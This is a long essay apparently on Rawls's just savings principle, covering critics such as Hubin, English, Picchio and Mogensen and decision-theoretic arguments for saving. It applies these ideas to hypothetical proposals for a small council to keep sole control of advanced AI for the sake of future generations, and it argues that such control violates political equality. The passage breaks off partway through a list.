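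The fourth generation in the table consumes about three and a half times as much as the first and has no duty to add to its capital. Rawls mentions two earlier writers who were troubled by this kind of inequality between generations. He paraphrases the Russian socialist Alexander Herzen as calling human development a kind of "chronological unfairness", because those who live later profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifice. Immanuel Kant found it disconcerting that earlier generations should carry their burdens only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last should have the good fortune to live in the completed building.

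Rawls calls these feelings "entirely natural" but misplaced. Economic benefits can pass only from earlier people to later ones. Since nobody can change this, Rawls thinks it is neither just nor unjust, though institutions can deal with it unjustly. On this reasoning, the first generation in the table can't complain that its descendants gave it nothing in return, but it could complain about a schedule that took 60 of its 100 units, because a lower rate was possible.

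Rawls also rejects Kant's picture of the earlier generations as builders for the last one. He says that every generation has its own aims and none is subordinate to another, so reaching the final stage is not what gives the whole process its meaning. The people living at that stage do not have to be rich, either.

This doesn't fully answer the complaint. Rawls says that every generation gains from a reasonable rate of saving "except possibly the first", and in the table the first generation gives up 5 units and inherits nothing from earlier saving. Picchio reads the principle as a compromise that requires early generations to save but lightens their burden. On that reading, a low rate is the most Rawls can offer the first generation, because sparing it altogether would mean starting the saving later, and another generation would then be the first to save.

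### Equal weight for later people

Another way to lighten the burden would be to give later people's welfare less weight, as Arrow did when he suggested a discount of about 1% a year. Rawls rejects this kind of pure time preference, in which something counts for less merely because it comes later.

Rawls argues in part that time preference could work in either direction. People in 2030 might give less weight to people in 2130 because they seem far away, but people in 2130 could discount the people of 2030 for the same reason, and Rawls sees no grounds for preferring one discount to the other. Someone in the original position doesn't know which of the two dates she lives at, so she wouldn't agree to either. He thinks that when a society discounts the future in this way, the living are taking advantage of their position in time to favour themselves.

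Rawls allows people to take account of uncertainty and changing circumstances, and to use an interest rate to ration limited funds for investment. So a government may give less weight to a benefit in 2130 because it might never arrive, but not simply because it would come later.

Rawls agrees with Sidgwick and Ramsey on this point, but he doesn't arrive at a savings rate like Ramsey's 60% because he doesn't aim to maximise total welfare. If capital is very productive and the future is very long, a utilitarian can nearly always find later gains large enough to outweigh a present sacrifice, especially since more capital and better technology could support a larger population. Poor generations might then have to make heavy sacrifices for people who are far better off. Rawls thinks balancing one group's losses against another's gains is even harder to justify between generations than among contemporaries.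 He doesn't say why, but presumably it matters that the losers will be dead before anyone can compensate them.

A utilitarian could lower the required rate of saving by giving less weight to the welfare of later people, and Rawls concedes that this might improve the results. But he thinks that anyone who needs this correction has "started from an incorrect conception". He instead gives someone born in 2500 the same weight as someone alive today and drops the goal of maximizing total welfare, so neither can demand that others save enough to achieve it.

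In his Global Priorities Institute talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen compares Rawls's modest demand with Arrow's savings rate of two thirds. At Arrow's rate, the first generation in the table would live on 33 units instead of 95. Mogensen isn't sure that the modest demand follows from Rawls's theory. He says philosophers first have to explain why the people in the original position would save at all, and how to deal with the savings schedule's effect on who is born and how many.

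A utilitarian might also object that a required saving rate of zero is as arbitrary as a discount. In the invented figures, if the fourth generation saved 10 more units, every later generation would gain another 40. The utilitarian would want to know why all those generations should forgo that gain so that one can keep 10 units. Rawls's answer depends on his view of the purpose of saving.

### The limits on sacrifice

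For Rawls, the purpose of saving is to bring about just institutions in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. He says that justice does not require early generations to save "so that later ones are simply more wealthy". The people in the original position choose their principles for institutions before they agree on saving, so they already know what they are saving for. The 40 extra units would make later people richer, but they wouldn't make their courts fairer or their votes more equal, because fair courts and equal votes are already secure by the fourth generation.

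Rawls doesn't think great wealth would do people much good. He says people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point more wealth is likely to get in the way, as "a meaningless distraction at best". In *The Law of Peoples* he traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who was content with a stationary state in which capital stops growing. Rawls attributes the opposite idea, that growth should go on for ever with no goal in sight, to the business class of a capitalist society. Many people outside that class would disagree with him, particularly if growth paid for cures for their illnesses. But his claim about justice doesn't depend on his view of wealth, because someone could love being rich and still accept that earlier generations had no duty to make her rich.

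A society may still save more if it wants to. Rawls imagines two free and reasonably governed countries that start out equally rich. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as wealthy as the second, and Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the second's benefit, because each chose its own way of living. He uses the example to argue about what countries owe each other, but it also shows how he regards saving after the duty to accumulate has ended. If America's institutions were just and secure, the leaders of Project Fortress could try to persuade its citizens to pay for more datacentres, but couldn't claim that citizens owed the datacentres to people born in the next century.

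While the duty to save lasts, poorer generations have to save less. Saving the same amount is harder for a hungry family than for a comfortable one, and Rawls thinks people can only agree to a rule that they could keep in good faith whichever generation they turned out to live in. Someone behind the veil of ignorance wouldn't choose a 50% saving rate for the earliest generations, because she might belong to one of them, even though she would benefit from it if she came later. She also wouldn't choose a rate of zero for every generation, because she would then inherit nothing if she came later.

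Rawls knew that some people would defend saving more than the fair rate, or unjust inequalities of wealth and authority, if the later benefits were large enough. His second priority rule, which puts justice ahead of efficiency and total welfare, allows an excessive rate of saving only if, on balance, it will "mitigate the burden of those bearing this hardship". The people who bear the hardship must themselves be better off than they would have been without the extra saving.

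Suppose the government of the second generation in the table takes 48 units instead of 12, leaving people 72 to live on instead of 108. The government says that this will raise the third generation's output from 168 to 312. That is true on the invented figures, but it doesn't satisfy the clause, because the second generation goes short and the third gets the benefit. Now suppose the extra money pays for sea defences, and without them floods would cost the second generation 50 units. People would have only 58 to live on without the defences, and they have 72 with them, so the government has a justification that Rawls could accept. That justification would fail if the floods threatened only rich landowners' coastal estates while farm workers inland paid for the defences.

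Rawls takes his example from Keynes, who observed that Europe could never have built up so much capital before the First World War if it had divided its wealth equally. Most of the extra income went to the new rich, who preferred the power that came with investing it to the pleasure of spending it. Rawls argues that Keynes's defence of this system can rest entirely on the interests of the working class of the time, even though the poor of one age seem to have suffered for the prosperity of the next. The defence is that these workers would have been even worse off under any other realistic arrangement. Rawls doesn't say whether this was true, and he thinks there are fairer and more efficient ways to raise living standards. The defence would fail if the workers of 1850 gained nothing and only their great-grandchildren benefited.

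The clause is hard to apply in less extreme cases because Rawls never specified a fair rate of saving. A government that took 40% from the second generation would clearly need an excuse, but it is harder to say whether one that took 15% would. The clause does specify what kind of excuse counts. If the leaders of Project Fortress wanted low-paid Americans to give up much more than their fair share for power stations and laboratories, they would need evidence that those same Americans would otherwise fare worse, perhaps because a hostile government would get the technology first. A forecast of how well people will live in 2135 would not be enough.

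## The argument that just savings rules out trading political equality for future benefits

The leaders of Project Fortress could accept Rawls's limits on saving and leave everyone's income alone, but keep sole control of the most capable AI. They could argue that people born later will gain so much from faster progress that today's citizens should accept having less say. Rawls never discusses such a proposal, but his theory contains four reasons to reject it. First, political liberty ranks above saving. Second, the purpose of saving is to secure just institutions. Third, some living people would lose power and others would gain it. Fourth, a society with just and secure institutions has no duty to accumulate more. The fourth reason is the weakest, because it depends on a favourable view of today's democracies that Rawls did not hold.

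### Saving ranks below political liberty

The figures in this table are invented. "Wealth" is the wealth of the poorest group in each generation. "Influence" compares a citizen outside the council with an insider who is just as able and interested in politics, so 100% means both have the same chance of affecting policy.

| Generation | Wealth, equal control | Wealth, concentrated control | Influence, equal control | Influence, concentrated control |
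|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living adults | 100 | 100 | 100% | 2% |
| Their children | 130 | 200 | 100% | 2% |
| Their grandchildren | 170 | 400 | 100% | 2% |

Concentrated control looks better on wealth alone. The poorest living adults lose nothing, their descendants are much richer, and the three generations have 700 units in total instead of 400. But under the lexical order, a society may compare the wealth columns only after it has satisfied the first principle. Concentrated control fails that principle because a citizen with 2% of an insider's influence doesn't have the fair value of political liberty, and it would still fail if the grandchildren's wealth rose from 400 to 4,000.

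Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, says this holds even when the government limits the liberties of the same people who gain. So the council couldn't justify itself even by tripling the wealth of living adults. Its actual offer is worse for them, because the gains go to other people.

The ranking also limits how an ordinary government may pursue growth. Picchio, who wants more saving than Rawls does, points out that Rawls wouldn't let a government force people into highly productive jobs, no matter how much richer the country would become.

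Rawls distinguishes between regulating a liberty and restricting it, and the council might reply that it is only regulating political liberty, as every government must. A debate needs rules of order because not everyone can speak at once, and these rules leave free speech intact if people can still argue for any doctrine. A law against publishing the design of a dangerous AI system might likewise count as regulation, provided citizens could find out what the law was for, argue against it and elect people to repeal it. The council's secrecy would be a restriction, because citizens can't argue about decisions that are hidden from them.

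This argument rests mostly on the priority of liberty. The just savings principle adds that later people's claim to capital ranks below basic liberties. But later people will also have basic liberties. If the council says that slower progress would leave them under a dictator, it is comparing present people's liberty with later people's liberty, and the ranking alone doesn't settle that comparison. Rawls's exceptions to the priority of liberty would then matter, and they require a justification that the people with less liberty could accept.

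### Giving up the end for the means

Rawls gives little weight to the grandchildren's extra 230 units because he describes the savings principle as an interpretation of people's natural duty to uphold and further just institutions. As far as justice goes, the extra units matter only if they help to make institutions just. In the table they don't, since the grandchildren who can change their government are the ones under equal control, who have less money.

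Political equality also helps keep other institutions just. Rawls writes that just background institutions "are unlikely to be either established or maintained" unless a society roughly preserves the fair value of the political liberties. He considers preserving that fair value at least as important as keeping markets competitive, and he thinks political injustices last much longer than the damage from imperfect markets.

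The council would also deplete some of the capital it claims to be building, because that capital includes civic skills. Following Mill, Rawls argues that people who are expected to vote form political opinions, learn to weigh interests other than their own, and get used to defending their views on grounds that others can accept. After two generations with 2% of an insider's influence, few citizens would have had much practice in those skills.

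A good objection to this argument is that people often give up some of a thing now to have more of it later. A farmer who eats less grain this winter to sow more in the spring hasn't confused the end with the means. If a country were too poor to pay its judges or count its votes, a period of unequal power that made it rich enough to do both might serve the purpose of saving. So the argument works against a council that promises wealth, but not against one that can show its rule is the way to just institutions. That would be hard to show in a country that can already afford courts and elections, since lack of money isn't what makes its institutions unjust.

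### Who loses and who gains

When a generation saves 5 units out of 100, nobody alive consumes those 5 units, and the country uses them to build a school. Political influence, by contrast, is relative, so if most citizens lose their say over what AI systems do, somebody else now alive gains it. In the table, the council gains power at once, decades before the grandchildren get their money.

This makes it hard to defend concentrated control as a form of saving. People behind the veil of ignorance accept saving because the same schedule binds every generation, so each can expect its predecessors to have done their share. Under the council, some living people give up power to others. The grandchildren's gains might be a reason for the transfer, but they don't make it a sacrifice by the whole generation.

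Saving has often made some living people more powerful, as it did the rich investors whom Keynes described. Rawls judges even that arrangement by its effect on the workers of the time. So a transfer of power among the living can be just, but the council has to justify it to the citizens who lose by it.

Some ways of protecting future generations limit every living citizen's political liberty equally. For example, a constitutional amendment might forbid any government to use AI for mass surveillance. Voters would lose the power to authorize it, and nobody else would gain that power. Rawls finds equal limits like this easier to justify than unequal political liberties. He would still want the amendment to make people's other liberties more secure, which it probably would.

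### Have today's societies saved enough?

In the steady-state stage, the living owe their successors no further growth, and the rich democracies may have reached that stage. They are far wealthier than most societies in history, and Rawls doesn't think it requires great abundance. In 1981 he took it as evident that the United States was able to run just institutions, so the priority of liberty applied there. He thought this ability depended on culture and political experience as well as wealth, and that a country could have it without being especially rich.

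But a society in the steady-state stage must have just institutions, which is a higher standard than being able to establish them. Rawls calls the failure to ensure the fair value of political liberty one of the main historical defects of constitutional government, and he says that the necessary remedies seem never to have been "seriously entertained". He also criticises the welfare state, which helps people after they have fallen into need but may allow inherited fortunes too large for political equality. He prefers a "property-owning democracy", which spreads productive property, education and training widely from the start. Few people would say that the United States has become one since he wrote. By Rawls's standards, it probably has enough wealth to establish just institutions but does not have them.

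So a defender of the council can fairly say that the country is still in the accumulation stage and that its citizens still owe their successors something. But they mostly owe reform, such as public funding of elections and wider ownership of capital. Some of these reforms would cost money, though there is no reason to think they require tripling the economy. Concentrated control would make the main remaining injustice worse.

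The defender might argue that if institutions aren't just until accumulation ends, the whole accumulation stage is a transition, and the principles for a just society don't apply yet. Picchio considers a version of this worry about the difference principle and rejects it, because he takes saving to be a problem for a just society, not for one still in transition. The 1981 lecture gives a further reason to reject it, since for Rawls the priority of liberty applies as soon as a society could run just institutions, which may be long before it actually runs them.

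The world as a whole is further from the steady-state stage, since many countries have neither secure liberties nor the means to support them. But Rawls has no savings schedule for the world because, as Picchio explains, just savings belongs to his account of justice within a single society. For poor countries that can't yet sustain good institutions, *The Law of Peoples* proposes a duty of assistance, which lasts until they can. Philosophers disagree about how much this duty demands, but *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* notes that many critics of the duty accept it would require rich societies to do enough to end much of global poverty.

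This could help the council's case. If its control of AI would bring clean water and working courts to poor countries within ten years, people now living there would have a stronger claim than the grandchildren in the table, who will be comfortable anyway. But Americans could provide the same help through a government they can vote out. The council would have to show that only a government nobody can vote out would provide it, and the people it helped would have no more control over it than Americans did.

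### Hart's objection to the priority of liberty

The argument from rank depends entirely on the priority of liberty. In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Rawls hadn't adequately explained why people in the original position would agree to this priority. Rawls accepted that this was a serious gap.

Someone behind the veil doesn't know how much she will care about politics. She might turn out to be comfortable and politically ambitious, and be glad that liberty has priority, but if she turns out to be poor and bored by elections, she might gladly exchange her vote for a house, which that priority would forbid. Self-interest alone doesn't tell her which possibility to guard against. Rawls agrees that, in a large modern state, most citizens will care less about using their political liberties than about using the others. He also describes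 a classical liberal view on which, if people had to choose, a good sovereign who respected conscience and the rule of law would be far better than political liberty without the other freedoms, and the council might claim to be that sovereign.

Rawls bases one of his replies on self-respect. If status depended on income, one person could rise only if another fell, but a constitution can give everyone equal status as citizens. Rawls thinks people who accepted less than equal liberty would weaken their political position and publicly mark themselves as inferior.

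In the 1981 lecture, Rawls adds that the priority of liberty rests on a liberal conception of the person. Hart had supposed that it rested on rational self-interest alone. On the liberal conception, citizens have a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good in life. They need the basic liberties to develop and use both capacities. A citizen who sells her vote gives up one of the main ways of applying her sense of justice to the laws she lives under.

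These replies show that political liberty is very important, but less clearly that it should always come first. *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* finds that two of the three arguments for this priority in *A Theory of Justice* fail because Rawls shows only that the liberties serve an essential purpose and then concludes that they have absolute priority. The criticism seems right. Sleep is essential to health, but people reasonably give up an hour of it for a good enough reason. Rawls himself opens the book by denying that a greater good for others can make up for some people's loss of freedom, but he then concedes that he has no doubt put such claims too strongly.

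Suppose, then, that political equality has great but finite weight. In another invented example, it is worth 1,000 units to each person. Concentrated control would take it from all 8 billion people now alive and give each of a trillion later people extra wealth worth 10 units. The living would lose 8 trillion units and later people would gain 10 trillion, so someone who simply adds up gains and losses would favour the council.

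But later people can lose political equality too. If there is a probability p that the control will last for ever, the expected result in trillions of units is:

10 − 8 − 1,000p

This is negative if p is more than 0.2%, or one chance in 500. Anyone who gives later people's wealth full weight should do the same for their political equality, so the council would have to be at least 99.8% confident that its control would end. Its defenders could instead claim a much larger benefit. If each later person gained 2,000 units, the benefit would outweigh the loss even if concentrated control were certain to be permanent. If political equality has a finite weight, the answer depends on forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence.

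Rawls could avoid this calculation without giving liberty infinite weight. His objection to weighing many people's combined gains against other people's losses doesn't depend on the priority of liberty. If we compare people one at a time, a living citizen loses 1,000 units and a later person gains 10. The later person's claim is weaker, and a trillion other people having the same claim doesn't strengthen it. On this view, the trade is worth considering only if some later individual would otherwise lose something as serious as political equality. Protection from slavery or an early death might qualify, but a larger income would not.

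### Is control of AI economic or political power?

Apex might object that this argument applies the wrong principle. It could say that its power is economic, since it owns datacentres and sells a service, so the difference principle applies, and that the poorest Americans are doing well.

Rawls provides some support for this argument. He distinguishes a liberty from its worth, which is how useful it is to the person who has it. A rich woman and a poor woman have the same freedom of speech, although the rich one can buy a newspaper company. In Rawls's view, this doesn't violate the poor woman's liberty, and the difference principle compensates her, because she would have less to spend under any other arrangement. Apex could say that its executives and customers have the same political liberties, and that only the worth of those liberties differs.

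But Rawls requires the political liberties, unlike the other liberties, to be roughly equal in worth as well, so Apex can't defend its political influence by showing that the poor have gained financially. Rawls also wants productive property widely spread, partly to prevent a small group from "controlling the economy and indirectly political life itself".

Asking what the owner of an AI system can decide helps distinguish economic power from political power. Suppose one company had the only AI that could design new medicines, and regulators could set its prices or break it up. Its power would be mainly economic, and the main question would be whether patients and the poor benefited. A company whose systems draft the laws, brief the lawmakers and filter the news has political power, even if it won every contract by offering the lowest price. Some cases will fall in between and be hard to classify.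 For example, officials might be afraid to cross a company that supplied computing power to the army, the tax office and the courts, even if it never asked for a favour.

Nationalising Apex wouldn't necessarily help. Rawls wants political parties to be independent of large concentrations of private power where there is private property, and of government control and bureaucratic power under liberal socialism. If officials whom nobody could overrule took over Apex's systems, citizens would have no more influence than before.

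### The worst off of later generations

An advocate of concentration could also appeal to Rawls's concern for the poor by arguing that "the least advantaged" should include people not yet born. Rawls says at one point that the difference principle applies to the long-term prospects of the least favoured "extending over future generations". If the poorest grandchildren would have 400 units under the council and 170 without it, the difference principle might seem to require the council.

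Even on this reading, the difference principle ranks below the basic liberties, so the grandchildren's gain can't justify anyone's loss of political influence. The reading also fits badly with the council's plan, because the poorest people in the table are living adults with 100 units, and concentrated control does nothing for them. If the worst off of all generations came first, the council would have to help these people before making their grandchildren even richer. Rawls's separate principle for saving avoids this result and still protects the grandchildren.

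The wealth figures also leave out self-respect, which Rawls says a measure of advantage could include if necessary. A grandchild with 400 units and hardly any political say might then be worse off than one with 170 units and an equal say. But Rawls offers no way to convert self-respect into money, and some people would prefer the 400 units.

The objection is stronger if later generations might be much worse off than we are. Someone born under a permanent dictatorship in 2200 might be poorer than anyone in the table, and she would have no liberty either. But an advocate who wanted to help her wouldn't need to stretch the difference principle, because her most serious complaint, the lack of liberty, would fall under the first principle.

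### The four arguments for concentration

The argument from numbers fails on Rawls's principles because it treats a larger total benefit to later people as compensation for the liberties that people now alive would lose. It could still persuade someone who gives liberty a finite weight and adds up gains and losses across people, but only if the benefits were enormous or permanent control were very unlikely.

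In the first edition of his book, Rawls ruled out trading political rights for economic gains even when a person's influence on policy "would be marginal in any case". This bears on the argument from representation, which makes one more vote among billions seem almost worthless. Rawls also thinks the original position already represents every generation, and he expects the people there to choose equal liberty.

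The argument from the quality of the future resembles Edmund Burke's defence of aristocracy. Burke believed that the political wisdom of the great ruling families contributed to the general welfare from generation to generation. Rawls replies that benefiting society as a whole isn't enough, and that a defender of such a class must show that the people it excludes would have even fewer opportunities without it. Forethought's models estimate how much extra powerholders would improve the future, but don't cover what the excluded people could reasonably demand for themselves.

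The argument from safety and rivalry is the strongest. A government might claim that unless it takes charge of AI, its citizens will lose their own liberties to a foreign dictator or an uncontrollable AI system. This is the kind of reason Rawls requires, because it concerns the liberties of the people who would have less power. The government would still have to show that the danger was real and that projects under democratic control couldn't deal with it. Efficiency alone wouldn't be enough, even in an emergency. Rawls says that a country at war may not adopt a discriminatory draft merely because it is the least socially damaging way to raise an army.

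## Contract theorists who want more saving than Rawls

Rawls's savings principle requires little saving from a society that is already rich. Several philosophers who use his method think he underestimated what the living owe, and if they are right, the leaders of Project Fortress might have a somewhat stronger case. These philosophers reconsider what people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to, and conclude that they would agree to more saving than Rawls wanted. Their disagreement with him starts from a gap in his argument, which is that it is surprisingly hard to explain why those people would agree to save anything.

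### Why contemporaries would save nothing

Rawls assumes that the people in the original position know they are contemporaries, and that each wants as much as possible for herself. Suppose, with invented figures, that saving costs a generation 5 units and gives the next one 20. If a person's ancestors saved, she already has the 20 units, and if they didn't, she has nothing from them. Either way, she is 5 units better off if her own generation saves nothing, so she votes for a saving rate of zero. Not knowing which generation she belongs to doesn't change her vote, because the reasoning is the same in all of them. Rawls saw the problem. He wrote that earlier generations have saved or they haven't, and "there is nothing the parties can do to affect it".

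An assembly of everyone who will ever live wouldn't have this problem, since its later members would insist on some saving. Rawls rejected that idea because he thought it stretched fantasy too far. Mogensen offers a more convincing reason to reject it. The amount a society saves affects when people have children and with whom, so after enough generations two savings schedules might produce populations with nobody in common. The assembly would therefore be deciding who its own members were, and some of them would be voting on schedules under which they would never exist.

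### Rawls's two answers

In 1971 Rawls changed what the parties want. He asked readers to think of them as representing family lines and caring enough about their descendants to save something for them.

In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) thought this put Rawls on a slippery slope. If the parties may care about their relatives, it is unclear why they may not also care about other members of their church, or why their concern should stop at the next two generations. Hubin also doubted that family feeling would produce the principle Rawls was after, since a parent who cares about her children and grandchildren could vote to provide only for them. This might not matter much for machinery, because each generation would add to the stock and hand it on, but it would matter for oil or clean rivers, because a generation could leave enough for its grandchildren and a wasteland for the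 people after them.

Rawls could reply that the grandchildren will love their own grandchildren, so concern extends to later generations. But Hubin points out that this reply makes Rawls's change unnecessary. If people behind the veil can consider the attachments they will have in real life, ordinary self-interest already gives them a reason to save for their children.

English (1977), who had studied with Rawls at Harvard, made a related objection in *Justice between generations*. She argued that he had put his conclusion into the premises by assuming the concern for later people that he needed to justify. He also hadn't said how strong that concern was. Some parents would go hungry to send a child to college, others would go no further than buying a cheaper car, and some people have no children. The required rate of saving depends on which of these people is behind the veil.

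Hubin and English both noticed that Rawls's own assumptions support a better answer. His parties assume that everyone will obey the principles they choose. Hubin asked why this assumption shouldn't cover their predecessors too. If it does, a person who votes for a rate of 10% can assume that her ancestors saved 10%, and English concluded that self-interest would then lead her to vote for some saving. In the invented figures, she gives up 5 and receives 20.

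Rawls adopted this approach in his later books. He credited the suggestion to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit and acknowledged that English had reached it independently. The parties must now choose the savings schedule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Neither of these critics wanted heavy saving. English expected a slow rate, and she accepted that a society living at subsistence might never have a duty of justice to start saving. Hubin's proposal is narrower. His parties know which generation they belong to and that people tend to treat their children's interests as their own. They would therefore agree to save for the next generation or two, unless this caused severe hardship. On his view the living owe this duty to one another, because a person who ruins the environment wrongs the parents around her. Anything we should do for more distant generations is a matter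 of beneficence, which Hubin generally ranks below justice. So if he is right, the council can't appeal to justice on behalf of people born in 2135.

Rawls's second answer also has problems, and Mogensen describes several. It isn't clear what "want" means. The parties might most like their ancestors to have saved nearly everything. Or, if they are glad to be alive, they might want their ancestors to have done exactly what they did, since otherwise different people would have been born. Any past level of saving would then count as just, which is absurd.

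The condition looks like another convenient addition. The philosopher Daniel Attas defends it by appealing to a general requirement of Rawls's, which excludes any principle that is reasonable to follow only when others follow a different one. Mogensen replies that this doesn't rule out a savings rate of zero. A selfish generation does better by saving nothing, whatever other generations do, so its policy doesn't depend on others following a different principle.

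### Caution and the first generation

Even if the condition is acceptable, the first generation to save has no predecessors to benefit from. Picchio illustrates this difficulty with a table of payoffs, which represent each generation's general level of income and wealth.

| Savings rule | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
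| Two-stage saving (Rawls) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive saving (Picchio) | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

Rawls didn't use maximin to set the rate of saving, though many readers associate him with it. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this table, the worst outcome is the smallest number in each row. That number is 2 if nobody saves and 1 under either of the other rules, so parties using maximin would choose no saving. Picchio credits this result to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who reviewed Rawls's book soon after it appeared, but Rawls had seen it too.

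Assuming that each generation cares about its children doesn't fix maximin either. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, Arrow and Partha Dasgupta found that making the worst-off generation as well off as possible then produces a sawtooth pattern, in which one generation saves for its children, the children spend the gains, and the cycle starts again. The plan is also unstable, because the children care about their own children and would rather not be the ones who spend.

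*Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Arrow 1973) shows that maximin is the limiting case of a family of rules. Arrow was discussing the members of one society, but his formula also works for generations. Suppose a person thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the table's four columns. If U is the level in a column, she adds up 1/Uᵃ across each row and picks the row with the lowest total. The exponent a measures her aversion to risk.

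- If a is 1, no saving scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, and two-stage saving scores 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/5, or about 1.73. She chooses to save.
- If a is 2, no saving scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and two-stage saving scores 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + 1/25, or about 1.19. She chooses not to save.

As *a* gets larger, she gives more weight to the smallest number in the row, until only that number matters and she is following maximin. So a contract theorist can get a high or low rate of saving partly by deciding how cautious the parties are, since the veil of ignorance alone doesn't determine how cautious they are.

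### Picchio's argument for permanent growth

Picchio proposes the opposite extreme, maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He doesn't recommend it as a general rule. He starts from Rawls's account of when maximin makes sense, which is when people can't estimate probabilities, have little to gain above the level maximin guarantees, and risk an outcome they could hardly accept.

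Picchio agrees that the parties can't estimate the chance of being in the first generation, because they don't know how many generations there will be. But they have a lot to gain, since a later generation could have 5 instead of 2. And he thinks the worst outcome is tolerable, because a fair schedule requires little saving from poor generations. He argues that people in this position may reasonably aim for the best result.

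On this rule the parties prefer Rawls's schedule to no saving, because 5 is more than 2. But Picchio points out that Rawls gave them only these two options. He adds a third, which he calls the positive savings principle, under which every generation must leave the next one somewhat richer, however rich it already is. Picchio's schedule matches Rawls's until just institutions are secure. After that, the third generation has 4 instead of 5 because it is still saving, and later generations have more than 5. The parties choose positive saving because its best outcome is the highest in the table.

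Picchio also appeals to fairness. Later generations can't repay earlier ones, but each can pass on the kind of benefit it received. Under positive saving, every generation after the first both receives a benefit and passes one on. Under Rawls's schedule, the people who arrive once institutions are secure inherit a fortune and need only maintain it, which he regards as a kind of free riding. More tentatively, he cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's claim that growth has helped liberal values and democratic institutions to flourish over the last two centuries, while stagnation has coincided with declining civility and trust.

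Picchio acknowledges that growth may not continue indefinitely on a finite planet. He also concedes that extra capital produces less and less as it accumulates, so saving could become a heavy burden for very late generations, although better technology might make much of it unnecessary. He adds that the rich could take all the gains from growth unless taxes and transfers prevented it. His principle addresses some of these problems by allowing a highly advanced society to save so little that the next generation is only slightly richer.

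Picchio's use of maximax is harder to accept. In his own table, the first generation loses half of what it could have had. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how heavily his argument depends on what counts as "tolerable". A poor family might call losing half its income a disaster, and if it did, his conditions for using maximax would not hold.

### Extreme and aggressive saving

An obvious objection to a rule that considers only the best outcome is that it seems to require early generations to save everything they can, so that later ones are richer still. Picchio considers two versions of this objection.

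Extreme saving requires severe sacrifices from early generations. Picchio mentions Stalin's five-year plans, which industrialised Russia but caused terrible suffering for the people living through them. He says the parties would reject a principle requiring such saving because it conflicts with the basic liberties, including the freedom to choose one's work. To adopt it, they would have to rank it above Rawls's first principle. Even if an extreme schedule left people free to choose their jobs, its outcome for the early generations would be unacceptable, so the parties would have no reason to use maximax.

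Aggressive saving is less brutal but more troublesome. Every generation but the last lives at level 1, which Picchio has already called tolerable, and passes on whatever it doesn't consume. The last generation spends everything and lives better than anyone could under positive saving, so maximax seems to favour this rule. Picchio answers that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last, because they think of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next, and nobody knows that she belongs to the final generation, outside exotic cases such as an approaching asteroid. With the last generation left out of the comparison, aggressive saving gives everyone only level 1.

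But the objection doesn't need a last generation. Suppose a rule keeps the first forty generations at level 1 and lets everyone afterwards live on the returns, at a higher level than steady growth would have reached by then. Maximax still appears to favour this rule. Picchio could say that it is unfair to the thirty-nine generations who inherit more capital than the first but are not allowed to enjoy any of it. That is a good reason to reject the rule, but it rests on fairness rather than maximax.

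The council's proposal closely resembles this rule, with political influence in place of income. Several generations go without equal influence so that later people can live very well. If fairness between generations rules out forty generations of forced saving, it should also count against the council.

### Treating the choice as evidence

Mogensen has a different explanation of why the parties would save. In a 2020 seminar, he suggested that philosophers had been using the wrong theory of rational choice. On causal decision theory, a rational person chooses the act she expects to cause the best outcome. On evidential decision theory, she chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she will choose.

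The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person is offered an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A highly reliable predictor has already decided what to put in the closed box, and put in the million only if the prediction was that she would leave the $1,000 behind.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because taking the extra $1,000 can't change whether the million is in the closed box. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value on the evidential calculation is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both.

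The two theories agree in most ordinary cases. Someone might reason that he will either get lung cancer or not, that he would enjoy smoking either way, and that he should therefore start. This reasoning fails on the causal theory because smoking causes cancer, and on the evidential theory because taking up smoking is evidence that he will get cancer.

The argument for saving nothing has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes. Ancestors saved or they didn't, and nobody can change that now. But in Rawls's ideal society every generation complies with whichever principle the parties choose. A person who chooses to save therefore gets evidence that her ancestors saved for her. In the figures used earlier, choosing to save is news of a net gain of 15 units, and choosing not to save is news of no gain at all. She can also allow for the risk of being in the first generation. If she gives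 that a probability of q, the expected news from saving is worth:

20(1 − q) − 5

This is positive as long as q is below 75%.

The proposal also deals with the worry about who is born. A person behind the veil already knows that she exists, so she learns nothing about this from choosing a savings principle, and she has no reason to favour whatever history produced her.

Mogensen argues that Rawls needed this disputed theory of choice for more than the savings problem. Rawls assumes that people in identical positions will all choose alike, so nobody has to worry about a failure to agree. An evidential reasoner can ignore that possibility, because she can infer from her own choice what the others will choose. A causal reasoner has to estimate what they will do independently of her choice, and she may need to know how bad a disagreement would be. The parties are also choosing principles that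 govern the class and circumstances people are born into. An adult can't cause her own birth to have gone differently, although she might learn something about it from her choice.

This explains why the parties would save but not how much. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, take that further step. They assume that the parties weigh outcomes by their probability, and they ask how to do this when a later generation might never exist. In one of their cases, the first generation can keep 5 units for itself, or it can save and live on 1. If it saves, there is an even chance that a second generation will exist and enjoy 13. They consider three ways to value saving:

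1. Average what each possible generation can expect if it exists. The first expects 1 and the second 13, so the answer is 7, and saving is better than keeping the 5.
2. Treat every position a person might occupy as equally likely. There are three of these, with 1, 13 and 1 units, so the answer is 5, and the choice is a tie.
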